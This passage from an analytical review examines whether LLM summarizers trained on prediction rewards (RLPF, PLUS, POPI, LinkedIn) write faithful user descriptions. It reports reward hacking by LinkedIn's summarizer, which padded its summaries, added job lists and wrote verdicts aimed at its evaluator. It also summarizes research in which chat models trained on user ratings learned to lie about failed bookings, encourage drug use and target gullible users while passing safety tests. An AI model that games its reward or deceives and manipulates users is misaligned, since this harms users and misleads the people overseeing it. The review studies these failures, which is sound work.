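*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* includes a partial replication of RLPF with a smaller summarizer, trained only on clothing purchases. The trained summarizer's descriptions led to better next-item picks than the untrained summarizer's for clothing, books, electronics and sports goods. For places on Google, accuracy fell from 27% to 25%.

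PLUS is useful for testing accuracy because most of its users are simulated, so their descriptions can be compared with true ones. In one dataset, each user chooses answers either for helpfulness or for honesty. In a harder one, users care about some combination of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Nam and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model that reads the user's true preference instead of a description.

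| What the reward model reads | Helpfulness or honesty | Four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| The user's past examples | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Untrained description | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS description | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| True preference (oracle) | 69.1% | 70.6% |

On the easier dataset, the PLUS descriptions were as useful as true descriptions. On the harder one, they produced about half the improvement that true descriptions did. The summarizer received only two to four examples per user, which may have been too few to identify a combination of qualities.

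Matching the oracle shows that a description carries about as much usable information as the true preference. But the description may not state that preference, because the two models trained together and could have developed a private code. Counting how often the descriptions name the right quality could settle this, but Nam and colleagues do not report such a count.

Chen and colleagues tested POPI mainly on three sets of simulated users. In ELIX, users want scientific explanations at one of five levels, from child to expert. In Review, they want media reviews with a certain tone and length. In Roleplay, they have detailed invented biographies. GPT-4o, as the judge, saw the true persona and chose between two answers from the same generator, one written with the description and one without it.

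| Dataset | Length before training | Length after training | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 536 tokens | 53 tokens | 47% | 64% |
| Review | 535 tokens | 321 tokens | 58% | 81% |
| Roleplay | 529 tokens | 200 tokens | 39% | 55% |

A win rate of 50% means that the description made no difference. The untrained descriptions for Roleplay were therefore worse than no description, and the trained ones were a little better than none.

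The descriptions shrank even though POPI has no length penalty. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summarizer had little reason to keep text that did not help predict preferences. Brevity alone does not explain the higher win rates, because the win rate stayed at 48% when the researchers told the untrained summarizer to write short descriptions of ELIX users.

### Whether other readers can use the descriptions

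One way to look for a private code is to check whether anyone else can use the descriptions. In PLUS, the gain appeared only when the summarizer and the reward model were both trained. Training both gave 69% to 70% on the helpfulness-or-honesty data. A trained summarizer with a fixed reward model reached between 42% and 53%, and an untrained summarizer with a trained reward model reached about 60%. Even descriptions by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gave a trained reward model only 59%.

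Nam and colleagues conclude that a summarizer needs to learn from its reader which facts are useful, but a private code between the two would produce the same pattern. The low scores with a fixed reward model are also hard to interpret, because that model's predictions were close to guesses, so the summarizer could learn little from its rewards.

Tests on real users provide evidence against a code. Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training, descriptions of people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. The descriptions raised its accuracy in predicting which answer a person preferred from 52% to 73% on controversial topics, and from 66% to 72% for people not in the training data. The stronger GPT-4.1 gained about three points on controversial topics and nothing for new people. The descriptions evidently contained ordinary English that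 an outside model could use. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from training, because Nam and colleagues do not report GPT-4o's accuracy with descriptions from an untrained summarizer. They also did not repeat the test on the simulated users, where training had helped most.

POPI normally keeps its generator frozen while the summarizer trains. When Chen and colleagues alternated between training the two, the win rate was 55% with the generator trained alongside the summarizer and 17% with a frozen one. The two models may have developed a shared code, but length could also explain the gap. The descriptions had grown from about 220 tokens to almost exactly 2,048, probably the maximum allowed, and the frozen generator may have performed badly because it had not been trained on descriptions that long.

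With the usual frozen generator, the descriptions worked with a much wider range of models. Chen and colleagues gave them to eight models not used in training, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Training raised the average win rate from 56% to 71% on ELIX and from 54% to 80% on Review, but only from 48% to 53% on Roleplay, where the win rate with one model, Mistral Small, fell from 69% to 48%. RLPF's gains also carried over when Wu and colleagues replaced the Gemini predictor with a model from Google's older PaLM 2 family. Accuracy rose from 58% to 67% for films and from 69% to 73% for books.

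Chen and colleagues also checked the ELIX descriptions for gibberish. The 50,000 most common English words covered 99.8% of the tokens, compared with 98.8% in a standard collection of American prose. They found no strings such as "aaa" or "qwty". Wu and colleagues applied a readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. Scores rose slightly for films and books but fell from 47 to 23 for places, although they doubt that the formula suits this kind of text.

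A more demanding test is whether people can use a description. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (2024) presents LangPTune, a summarizer that also learns from how well its descriptions support recommendations. Crowdworkers read a description and tried to predict the user's next film. Both they and GPT-4 were more accurate with descriptions from the trained summarizer than with those from the untrained one, so the improvement could not have come from a code that only one model understands.

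The false sentence "Dana has coeliac disease" would pass all of these tests, because it uses common words and would lead both models and crowdworkers to expect a gluten-free recipe. Transfer between models is good evidence that the readers respond to the ordinary meaning of a description. But a false statement whose meaning helps readers predict transfers as well as a true one, and a stereotype may transfer especially well, because many models have learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

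### Results with real users

PRISM is the only one of Nam and colleagues' datasets with real users. It covers 1,500 people in 75 countries and includes their survey ratings of how much they value qualities such as creativity and factuality in a chatbot. Nam and colleagues trained on data from 1,000 of these people.

| What the reward model reads | Known users, new conversations | New users |
|---|---|---|
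| Nothing about the user | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Untrained description | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS description | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| The user's survey ratings | 62.6% | 62.3% |

For known users, PLUS scored 3.1 points higher than a model given no information about them. Its lead over descriptions from an untrained summarizer was smaller and could easily be due to chance, since the test had only about 1,000 comparisons and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. For new users, PLUS did worse than a model given no description. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small relative to the variety of its users.

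Their most striking result is nevertheless about new users. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered these users' questions with and without a PLUS description, and the answers written with one won 72% of the comparisons for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. A reward model given each user's survey ratings, not a person, judged the answers. Such a model is weak. In the table, it correctly predicts new users' real choices 62.3% of the time, slightly less often than a model given no information about them.

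The 72% win rate shows that the descriptions moved GPT-4o's answers towards what the scoring model favours for users with those ratings, but not whether the users themselves would have liked the answers more. It is also unclear whether each description had to match its user to have this effect. Nam and colleagues could have tested this by giving GPT-4o the description of a different user. If the win rate had stayed near 72%, the descriptions would have been working as general advice on how to write a good answer.

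The three descriptions that Nam and colleagues print beside users' survey ratings do not rule out this possibility. All three recommend clear or detailed explanations, which would suit many people. All three users gave factuality the top rating of 100, but only one description mentions a preference for facts. Another contains a sentence about what "the assistant prefers" rather than what the user prefers.

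A generator can change the meaning of a user description, as it did in one of the personalized answers. The summarizer's task was to record what the user wanted from an AI assistant, and it wrote that the user valued "personalization, autonomy, and balanced perspectives." When the user asked about the appeal of owning cats, the generator wrote that the animals' autonomy might resonate with "your appreciation for independence." It had turned a preference about chatbot answers into a mildly complimentary character trait.

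### What the printed descriptions contain

RLPF comes closest to a direct test of faithfulness. Wu and colleagues gave an LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a user's history and two descriptions, and asked which was better at containing only facts that the history supported. These are the shares of comparisons that the prediction-trained description won, leaving out ties:

| Compared with | Films | Books | Places |
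|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained description | 61% | 73% | 78% |
| Description trained on judged quality | 63% | 40% | 50% |

The first row is encouraging, since the reward did not include faithfulness. But the untrained descriptions were easy to beat. Some copied the user's history, and others listed favourite films, such as *The Godfather*, that the user had never rated. A win also doesn't show how many errors remain, because a description with three invented facts should beat one with five.

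The judge's factuality verdicts seem to reflect more than factual accuracy. The judge rated factuality, conciseness, readability and overall quality in a single reply, and for films the four win rates against untrained descriptions lie between 61% and 63%. It declared a tie on factuality in only one of 7,520 film comparisons. Two descriptions without errors should tie on factuality, so either such pairs were extremely rare or the judge often chose on other grounds.

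The second row compares a summarizer rewarded for judged quality with one rewarded for prediction. The first won clearly on books but lost on films. Its descriptions were often vague. It described one reader as "looking for books that are well-written, thought-provoking, and have high ratings", which gives a judge of factuality little to object to. Rewarding prediction may produce more specific claims, which have more chances to be wrong.

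Wu and colleagues print six prediction-trained descriptions beside the histories they came from, and three of them contain claims that the history does not support:

- One user "appears to enjoy" visiting attractions such as the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The museum is not among the 50 places in the history.
- Another has made visits to Manhattan. Nearly all of this user's places are on Staten Island, and none is in Manhattan.
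- A third has enjoyed films from France and Italy. By Wu and colleagues' own count, the history contains none from either country.

Wu and colleagues point out only the error about films, though they acknowledge that some invention and repetition remain after training. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but in these errors the summarizer filled in what was typical of people like the user. Many people who eat out around New York City have been to the Metropolitan Museum, and many film enthusiasts have seen French films.

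The descriptions also contain stock phrases. Both printed film descriptions end with the claim that the user is "always up for a good recommendation", although a list of rated films doesn't show whether someone welcomes recommendations.

In another experiment, on films, Wu and colleagues varied the target length of the descriptions. Longer descriptions generally led to better predictions but lower scores from the LLM judge. In this range of lengths, a developer who looked only at the prediction reward would have chosen descriptions that the judge scored lower.

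POPI's printed examples can be compared with the true personas, and on ELIX training mostly brings a clear improvement. The untrained summarizer wrote much the same long text for everyone. After training, the description of a child specifies simple definitions and that of an expert specifies technical jargon. But the college student's description contains the instruction "Acknowledge the user's expertise", which is almost identical to the expert's. Chen and colleagues used no approval reward here, so flattery can evidently appear as a by-product of training for prediction. Students and experts may have preferred similar answers, in which case the summarizer lost little by treating a student as an expert.

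A different problem appears in the description of a preteen, which states that suitable answers "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". Asked how a thermostat works, the generator wrote for this user that the thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too hot. Small models make such mistakes anyway, so one answer does not prove that the description caused the error. Still, listing inaccuracy among a user's preferences could encourage inaccurate answers.

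On Roleplay, the trained summarizer wrote one description that is about the assistant instead of the user, a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability. It begins, "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics". Chen and colleagues explain that when the reward gives only a weak signal, the KL penalty pulls the summarizer back towards chatbot behaviour. The win rate on Roleplay still rose from 39% to 55%. If many descriptions were like this one, much of the gain came from removing misleading text about the user, and little from describing the user better.

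### Why prediction can favour accuracy, and where it stops

Wu and colleagues argue that a description must be factually consistent to support accurate predictions. This holds when a false claim would make a frozen reader mispredict the user's choices, because the misprediction lowers the reward.

In the simplest dataset in PLUS, half of the simulated users prefer to hear about cats and half about dogs. The untrained summarizer sometimes missed this preference and wrote, for instance, that a user liked "short, factual information". The trained one wrote that a user was interested in "cat behavior and properties, excluding topics related to dogs". Nam and colleagues then tested the trained summarizer on users who preferred rabbits or birds, animals that had not appeared in its training. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 86% for the untrained summarizer, although both figures are uncertain by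 about ten points.

The argument applies only to claims that affect the predictions, and its strength depends on how often they do. If an invented claim makes the reader get one more question in 50 wrong, it lowers the average reward by 0.02. At an accuracy of 70%, a single right-or-wrong reward has a standard deviation of 0.46, so the versions of the description with and without the claim would each need about 4,000 questions before the difference reached two standard errors. RLPF uses one question per description. Training covers nearly a million descriptions in total, so it can discourage a general habit of making such claims, but only weakly.

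Easy questions further weaken the pressure to be accurate. RLPF picks its wrong options at random, so a rough idea of the user is often enough to answer correctly. If the three wrong options are scattered across New York state, a reader who knows only that the user stays around New York City will often pick the right place. The false visit to Manhattan doesn't hurt the prediction in that case, and it may even help by making the city more prominent in the summary.

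Group membership is sometimes the best evidence available about a user. Chen and colleagues also tested POPI on AlignX, a large dataset of forum discussions. When the history consisted of demographic facts, the frozen generator favoured the right comment 60% of the time after being given the trained summarizer's description. When the history consisted of the user's past choices or own posts, it did so 50% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A summarizer trained on such data earns most of its reward from what it can infer from demographics, though this does not show that POPI wrote stereotypes.

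Successful prediction does not prove that a description is accurate. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* infers from better predictions of purchases and ratings that its trained descriptions are more faithful. Its own case study shows the weakness of this inference, since one purchase cannot settle which account of a user is right. The user had bought workwear, accessories and some children's clothes, and the next purchase was for a baby. In the main text, the paper criticizes rival descriptions for overemphasizing children's clothing, which it calls infrequent, and praises the new one for focusing on workwear. In the caption of the same example, it praises the new description for capturing the "key children's apparel signal".

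A summarizer can also raise its reward by guessing the answer and writing the guess into the description. Arora and colleagues noticed this at LinkedIn, where their summarizer sometimes added a list of jobs the member might like.

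## Reward hacking seen in LinkedIn's member summaries

LinkedIn's summarizer raised its reward in three ways without describing the member (LinkedIn's word for a user) any better. It added the job list, wrote longer and longer summaries, and, under one version of the reward, wrote verdicts aimed at the model that scored it. Arora and colleagues document all three in their February 2026 paper. LinkedIn uses the resulting summaries in live job search.

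### How LinkedIn trains the summarizer

The summarizer has 1.7 billion parameters. It reads an average of about 5,000 tokens per member, taken from the member's profile, other professional data and search logs. A larger frozen model, the evaluator, then reads the summary instead of these records and predicts how the member responded to real job postings.

Arora and colleagues tried three rewards. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the evaluator receives the summary and one job posting and predicts, yes or no, whether the member would apply. The summarizer receives the reward if the prediction matches what the member did. The log-probability reward uses the same question but equals the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the right answer. Under the ranking reward, the evaluator ranks five postings by likely interest, and the summarizer's reward is higher the better the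 ranking fits the member's behaviour.

The training data are about 200,000 examples from one month of activity, and the test examples come from the following two weeks. For the yes-or-no question, the researchers used equal numbers of applications and non-applications, so an evaluator that always answered no would be right only half the time. The summarizer writes four summaries of each member, and a variant of GRPO compares their rewards. Training also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which evidently did not prevent the failures.

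### Summaries that kept growing

The summarizer has no information about which posting the evaluator will receive. A longer summary mentions more skills, roles and companies, so it is more likely to contain the words that determine the evaluator's answer. Without a length limit, the summaries kept getting longer.

Ju and colleagues cite LinkedIn's work when they warn about profiles padded with generic text. Padding probably explains only part of the summaries' length. When Arora and colleagues later cut finished summaries down to their first few lines, predictions got worse, so some of the removed text contained useful information.

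They took three steps against the growth. They chose a variant of GRPO that does not encourage long outputs, asked the summarizer for two or three sentences, and subtracted a penalty from the reward of any summary over 150 tokens:

penalty = 0.00001 × (length − 150)².

The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for a summary of 160 tokens, 0.1 for one of 250 tokens, and about 1 for one of 466 tokens. Additions can still raise the total reward. Under the log-probability reward, a sentence that raises the evaluator's probability for the right answer from 80% to 90% gains 0.12, which is enough to offset the entire penalty on a summary of 258 tokens. Arora and colleagues report that their measures stopped the runaway growth. But the penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so an invented skill adds no more to it than a real one of the same length.

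### Lists of predicted jobs

In one published example, the summarizer described a member who was looking for work as a warehouse manager. It then added a ranking that nobody had asked for, headed "Relevance Ranking", which listed four jobs: warehouse manager, assistant manager, sales consultant and manager in general. An evaluator deciding whether this member would apply for a given job can just look for the job on the list.

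In one passage, Arora and colleagues treat these lists as additions that the member's records may not support. In another, they call the list a potentially useful feature and suggest asking members to rank their own preferences. The second view has some merit, because the summarizer was given thousands of tokens that the evaluator was not, and its guess may be good. But "sales consultant" is still a guess, and the only signs of sales in the rest of the summary are a search for "Sales Coordination" and a skill in lead generation.

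LinkedIn banned the lists because it could not reliably check a ranking for every member. The lists always appeared as a new paragraph, so any summary with more than one paragraph now gets a reward of −1. Suppose that three of a member's four summaries are single paragraphs that each earn 1, and the fourth has a list and earns −1. The average reward is 0.5, so the summary with the list has an advantage of −1.5. A few such comparisons should be enough to discourage lists.

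This rule only checks the layout, so a summarizer can put the same predictions into its first paragraph, where the rule doesn't apply. Arora and colleagues say the rule was enough to keep the summaries grounded in the member's data, but that seems too strong.

### Verdicts written for the evaluator

The log-probability reward produced the clearest case of hacking. Arora and colleagues compare summaries of one synthetic member, a system administrator. The untrained summarizer mentioned 3.5 years of experience and skills in Linux, Azure and network administration. After training on log-probability, it wrote almost entirely about the member's job applications. It called the member "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and added that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high".

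The summarizer had started supplying a relevance score in its description of a system administrator. Such a score is the kind of quantity the evaluator is supposed to work out, rather than a fact about the person. The rule against lists would not have caught this text, because it is all one paragraph.

Arora and colleagues attribute the failure to a selection effect, in which rewarding probability makes the summarizer concentrate on the few facts that make the evaluator most confident and drop subtler information that hardly changes its answer. An invented example shows why the right-or-wrong reward creates less of this pressure. Suppose members like this one apply to 85% of the cloud engineering jobs in the data, and the evaluator always gives the answer it considers more likely.

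| Evaluator's probability of an application | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, after a plain summary | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| 85%, the true rate | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| 95%, after an emphatic verdict | 0.85 | −0.49 |

The evaluator answers yes in every row, so the right-or-wrong reward stays the same. The log-probability reward is highest when the evaluator's probability matches the true rate, but it is still higher for an emphatic verdict that pushes the probability above that rate than for a plain summary that leaves the evaluator too cautious. Unlike the right-or-wrong reward, it doesn't in theory encourage guessing the base rate, but LinkedIn's summarizer hacked it most.

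Some of the text sounds like praise, such as the claim that the system administrator has "a strong track record", which refers only to applying for jobs. The reward depended on predicting engagement, not on members' approval, so the summarizer could increase it by making the evaluator more confident but not by pleasing the system administrator. The case is evidence that a summarizer will learn to write for whichever model computes its reward, not that it will learn to flatter users.

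### What the judge measured

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, scored summaries from all three trained versions. Arora and colleagues refined its instructions on a small set of human-annotated summaries, and human annotators then verified its scores and reasons.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Log-probability | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
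| Ranking | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

The judge scored accuracy by checking whether at least one of the member's records supported each claim, so the score measures faithfulness to those records. If the score is the share of supported claims, a ten-claim summary has about one unsupported claim under the right-or-wrong reward and about one and a half under the log-probability reward.

The gap between the rewards is consistent with the signs of hacking in the printed example, and the drop in conciseness is consistent with the example's repetitions. The coverage score, which measures how many of the member's sources the summary reflects, is less consistent, because it should have fallen if the log-probability summarizer ignored most of them. Perhaps the measure is too loose, because even a brief mention of a source may count.

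Arora and colleagues did not have the judge score the untrained summarizer, so the table shows only how the three rewards differ, not whether training made the summaries more or less faithful. In RLPF, by contrast, judged factuality rose with training.

### Skills inferred from a job title

Some members' records contain almost nothing. In one published example, the summarizer received only the member's educational background and current role in a secondary school. It wrote that the member's skills included leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office, and that the member was probably looking for roles in education, perhaps in management or curriculum development.

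Arora and colleagues count this as a benefit, because ranking systems work less well for new or inactive members and the inferred details give those systems information to use. LinkedIn takes a similar view of its feed, which is a separate system. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* describes a model that should be able to infer an interest in small modular reactors from the profile of an electrical engineer who mentions grid optimization.

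The inferred skills are plausible, but they are errors under the judge's definition because no record supports them. The summarizer marked the target roles as likely but stated the inferred skills as facts, so any system that later reads the summary will not easily distinguish them from skills the member listed.

These additions contain no new information about the member, but they can raise the reward if the evaluator would not have inferred them from the role and education alone.

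Suppose that Dana's profile contains only her job as a nurse and her degree. A summary might add that she is good with patients and is looking for a senior post on a ward, though she told LinkedIn neither. If Dana is trying to leave nursing, the summary would steer her search towards jobs she wants to avoid. Product recommenders can drift towards the typical user in a similar way. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) traced part of such a drift to each product's average score across all users. In one test, the number of different products that the recommender ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837.

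### The staff survey

Twenty LinkedIn employees from engineering, product, data science and management volunteered to rate the summaries written about them on a scale of 1 to 5. On average, they gave the summaries 4.0 for capturing their characteristics as job seekers and 4.05 for factual accuracy.

This is the only test in which people compared the summaries with what they knew about themselves, so it can catch mistakes that a judge who sees only the records would miss. One volunteer pointed out that the summary mentioned governance experience without saying it was in e-commerce. Given the average of 4.05, gross errors such as a wrong profession were probably uncommon among these 20 people.

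The results from twenty LinkedIn employees are weaker evidence about other members. Employees probably keep fuller profiles than most members, so they would rarely see the kind of guesswork the summarizer produced for the school employee. A group of twenty would also probably miss an error that affects one member in a hundred.

People can also give high ratings to vague descriptions of themselves. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, warned that personality descriptions can be so general that they apply to everyone. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report that Forer gave every student in a psychology class the same vague text, taken largely from an astrology book. The students believed that it described them individually and gave it an average accuracy rating of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

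LinkedIn's summaries contain job titles and technical skills, which are much easier to check than statements about character. But they also contain phrases like those in the right-or-wrong summary of the system administrator, who was "persistent" in applying for jobs and showed "a cautious approach". Many job seekers would accept both as descriptions of themselves. Arora and colleagues could have measured how readily people accept such phrases by also showing each volunteer the summary of a colleague in the same occupation.

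One volunteer rated the summary 3 for content and 4 for accuracy, and asked for more emphasis on machine learning and less on general data analysis if the target was a machine learning job. This request, though reasonable for a job seeker, is about how well the summary presents the person, not whether it is true.

### Offline tests and the live trial

Arora and colleagues put the new summaries in place of the hand-crafted text in LinkedIn's production model for predicting engagement. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that the model scores a job the member clicked on above one the member didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

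| What the model reads about the member | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hand-crafted text | 0.743 |
| Summary from a prompted, untrained model | 0.743 |
| Embedding | 0.745 |
| Raw records, 750 tokens | 0.747 |
| Summary trained on ranking | 0.749 |
| Summary trained on right-or-wrong predictions | 0.769 |
| The same summary, first three lines only | 0.759 |
| The same summary, first two lines only | 0.747 |

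The untrained summary added nothing, so the gain came from the training and not from summarizing itself. The gain also appeared in a model other than the evaluator, so it is unlikely to be explained by a code that only the summarizer and evaluator shared. But the table leaves out the summaries produced by training on log-probability, so it doesn't show whether their verdicts also influenced the production model.

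The summaries also raised the share of relevant jobs that appeared in the job search system's top ten by 3%. In a replay of old logs, they increased the rate of clicks on job alerts by 1.3% for members who had stated preferences and by 1.1% for those who had not. The 1.1% increase gives some support to the claim that guesses about members with little data are useful.

LinkedIn then ran a two-week A/B test on live traffic comparing a ranker that used the summaries with one that used hand-crafted features. With the summaries, the click rate rose by 1.48% and job applications by 1.2%, while dismissals fell by 1.8% relative to applications. All three changes were statistically significant.

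An A/B test is good evidence of cause and effect, so the summaries very probably led to the additional applications. But the test can't show that the summaries were accurate. An invented skill could lead the ranker to show a member jobs that look attractive, and the member might apply to several without being qualified for any. The test counted applications, not interviews or offers. It also had no group whose summaries LinkedIn had checked for unsupported claims, so it doesn't show what effect such claims had.

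LinkedIn now runs the summarizer every day. It cannot cover all of its more than 1.4 billion members, so it selects those whose summaries are probably out of date, for example because they have edited their profiles or applied for a job. The system can process 25 million members in 12 hours. It stores the summaries for other LinkedIn systems to use, so an unsupported claim that helped with one prediction can end up in systems where nobody tested its effects.

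### Two other rewards at LinkedIn

A related summarizer in LinkedIn's search system has a reward that includes a check on facts. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, give it as

reward = 1 − (length penalty) + λ × (quality score) if the prediction is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

A 32-billion-parameter model scores the summary's quality, combining factuality with how well the summary picks out what is important. λ sets the weight of this score.

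Under this formula, a faithful summary gets no reward if it leads to a wrong prediction, and a false one still gets most of the reward if it leads to a right one. The quality score can still discourage false summaries. For example, with a hypothetical weight of 0.2 and ignoring length, a faithful summary that scores 1 for quality and leads to a right prediction 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.84. A summary that scores 0 for quality would have to lead to right predictions more than 84% of the time to beat it, so inventing details that improve predictions only slightly would lower the average reward.

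Adding these summaries raised the AUC for predicting clicks from 0.673 to 0.677. Borisyuk and colleagues also found that summaries from an untrained model made predictions worse. These results are for the reward as a whole, so they do not show how many false claims the quality score removed.

LinkedIn's summarizer for job descriptions uses a reward that would have penalized the emphatic verdicts directly. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, reward a summary for leaving the ranking model's output as it was with the full text:

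reward = −KL(output with summary ‖ output with full text) − w × (summary length / full length)².

If the ranking model gives a job a 60% chance of being relevant after reading the full description, a summary that raises this to 95% receives a penalty of 0.33. Exaggeration therefore lowers the reward even when the job is relevant. With this method, the summaries were 93% shorter than the originals and ranking quality fell by only 2%.

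A summarizer for members could use the same reward, but it would inherit the ranking model's weaknesses in reading raw records. In Arora and colleagues' offline test, AUC rose from 0.747 with the raw records to 0.769 with the best trained summaries, so LinkedIn might have to give up most of that gain.

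## Experiments and deployments with user approval as the reward

LinkedIn trained its summarizer to predict what members did. Most of the evidence about using users' approval as the reward instead comes from models trained to answer users rather than describe them, so it applies only partly to a summarizer.

A summarizer has the same incentive as an answering model to please Dana at the expense of the truth or her own interests, but it can't flatter her directly. It can only write something that leads the generator to flatter her, and a frozen generator's safety training may prevent that. The summarizer also usually writes before anyone knows what Dana will ask. How often answering models learn to flatter or manipulate is therefore a poor guide to how often summarizers would.

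### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or drinking, and gives high ratings to replies that support it.
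- In booking conversations, the user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or a ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication. Simulated users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political conversations, the user asks about a contested issue in a way that reveals their own opinion.

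Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that can learn from good and bad examples without matched pairs, then made replies like the good ones more probable.

The model behaved well at first, apart from some of its advice, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model told her this was borrowing, not stealing, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. In booking conversations, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, ignored the error, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It left out the drawbacks of risky choices, which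 led more users to make them, and it agreed with even the most extreme political views. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

These simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a world in which harmful choices turn out well. The experiment shows that a model can learn bad behaviour when users reward it, but doesn't measure how often real users do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn it.

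### Singling out users who can be exploited

To test this, they divided the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user, headed "AI Memory", which listed their name, age, occupation, history, thought patterns and character traits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these descriptions, with instructions to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

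Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The way training picked its examples may have contributed, because if the top 6.25% of conversations count as liked, 2% of users could supply almost a third of the liked conversations.

In one comparison, the trained model's advice changed with the notes about the user. A simulated restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, asked whether a small dose would get him through his shifts. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take it. Williams and colleagues then replaced only the two lines about his character, describing him as willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family. With that change, the same model challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

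Notes that call a user gullible make the task easy. Williams and colleagues therefore tried weaker clues, with half the users gameable:

| What set gameable users apart | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A favourite colour mentioned in the notes | Targeted them, sooner than with notes about gullibility |
| Clear signs in the user's message, no notes | Targeted them, sooner than with notes about gullibility |
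| Faint signs in the user's message, no notes | Struggled after one message, succeeded after two |
| Nothing at the start, only how the user responded | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

In the colour test, gameable users had red belongings, such as a lucky armband, and the others had blue ones. Any detail that happens to correlate with being gameable can therefore guide the model. A filter that removed every mention of a user's weaknesses from a description would still leave in details like the red armband.

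### What a summarizer could learn from the same ratings

To exploit some users and not others, a model has to infer what kind of user it faces, and inferring this from a history is the summarizer's job. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote the notes and received no training, while the answering model learned how to use them. Neither this experiment nor Biddulph and Carroll's later one shows what the writer of the notes would learn if it also received the reward.

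Whether user approval rewards accurate descriptions probably depends on the generator. Suppose the generator already exploits users whose descriptions call them trusting. If the summarizer called a sceptical user trusting, the generator would produce a reply that the user dislikes, and the summarizer would lose reward. Approval would then favour accuracy about this one trait, and the generator would use the accurate descriptions to select users to manipulate.

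A frozen, safety-trained generator could push the summarizer in the opposite direction, toward flattering descriptions. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model learned more slowly from the notes about users' gullibility because such warnings make a model more careful. If so, the summary "Dana trusts advice too easily" would lead to a cautious answer and perhaps no thumbs-up, while "Dana has thought carefully about her finances" might get her the encouragement she wanted. Approval would then favour a false, flattering description over a true one that protected her.

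### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly changed, but its scores on standard safety tests improved, which made it look safer than it was.

In the second, GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed those in which the assistant's behaviour looked harmful. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.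 The filter missed this even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception.

The filter worked better on therapy and political conversations, where it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. A fact-checker for user descriptions could have the same problem if it rejected "Dana is a gifted writer" and accepted "Dana is a promising writer". The second claim is too vague to be false, but it could still lead to lenient feedback on her stories.

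Two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language mostly failed to detect the effects of the training. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. This would be expected if the harmful behaviour appears only in response to particular clues about the user, which general tests don't contain. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, which outsiders usually can't do. For a summarizer, this would mean checking descriptions separately for users who reward flattery, because an average over all users could hide flattering descriptions.

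### Love reactions at Meta

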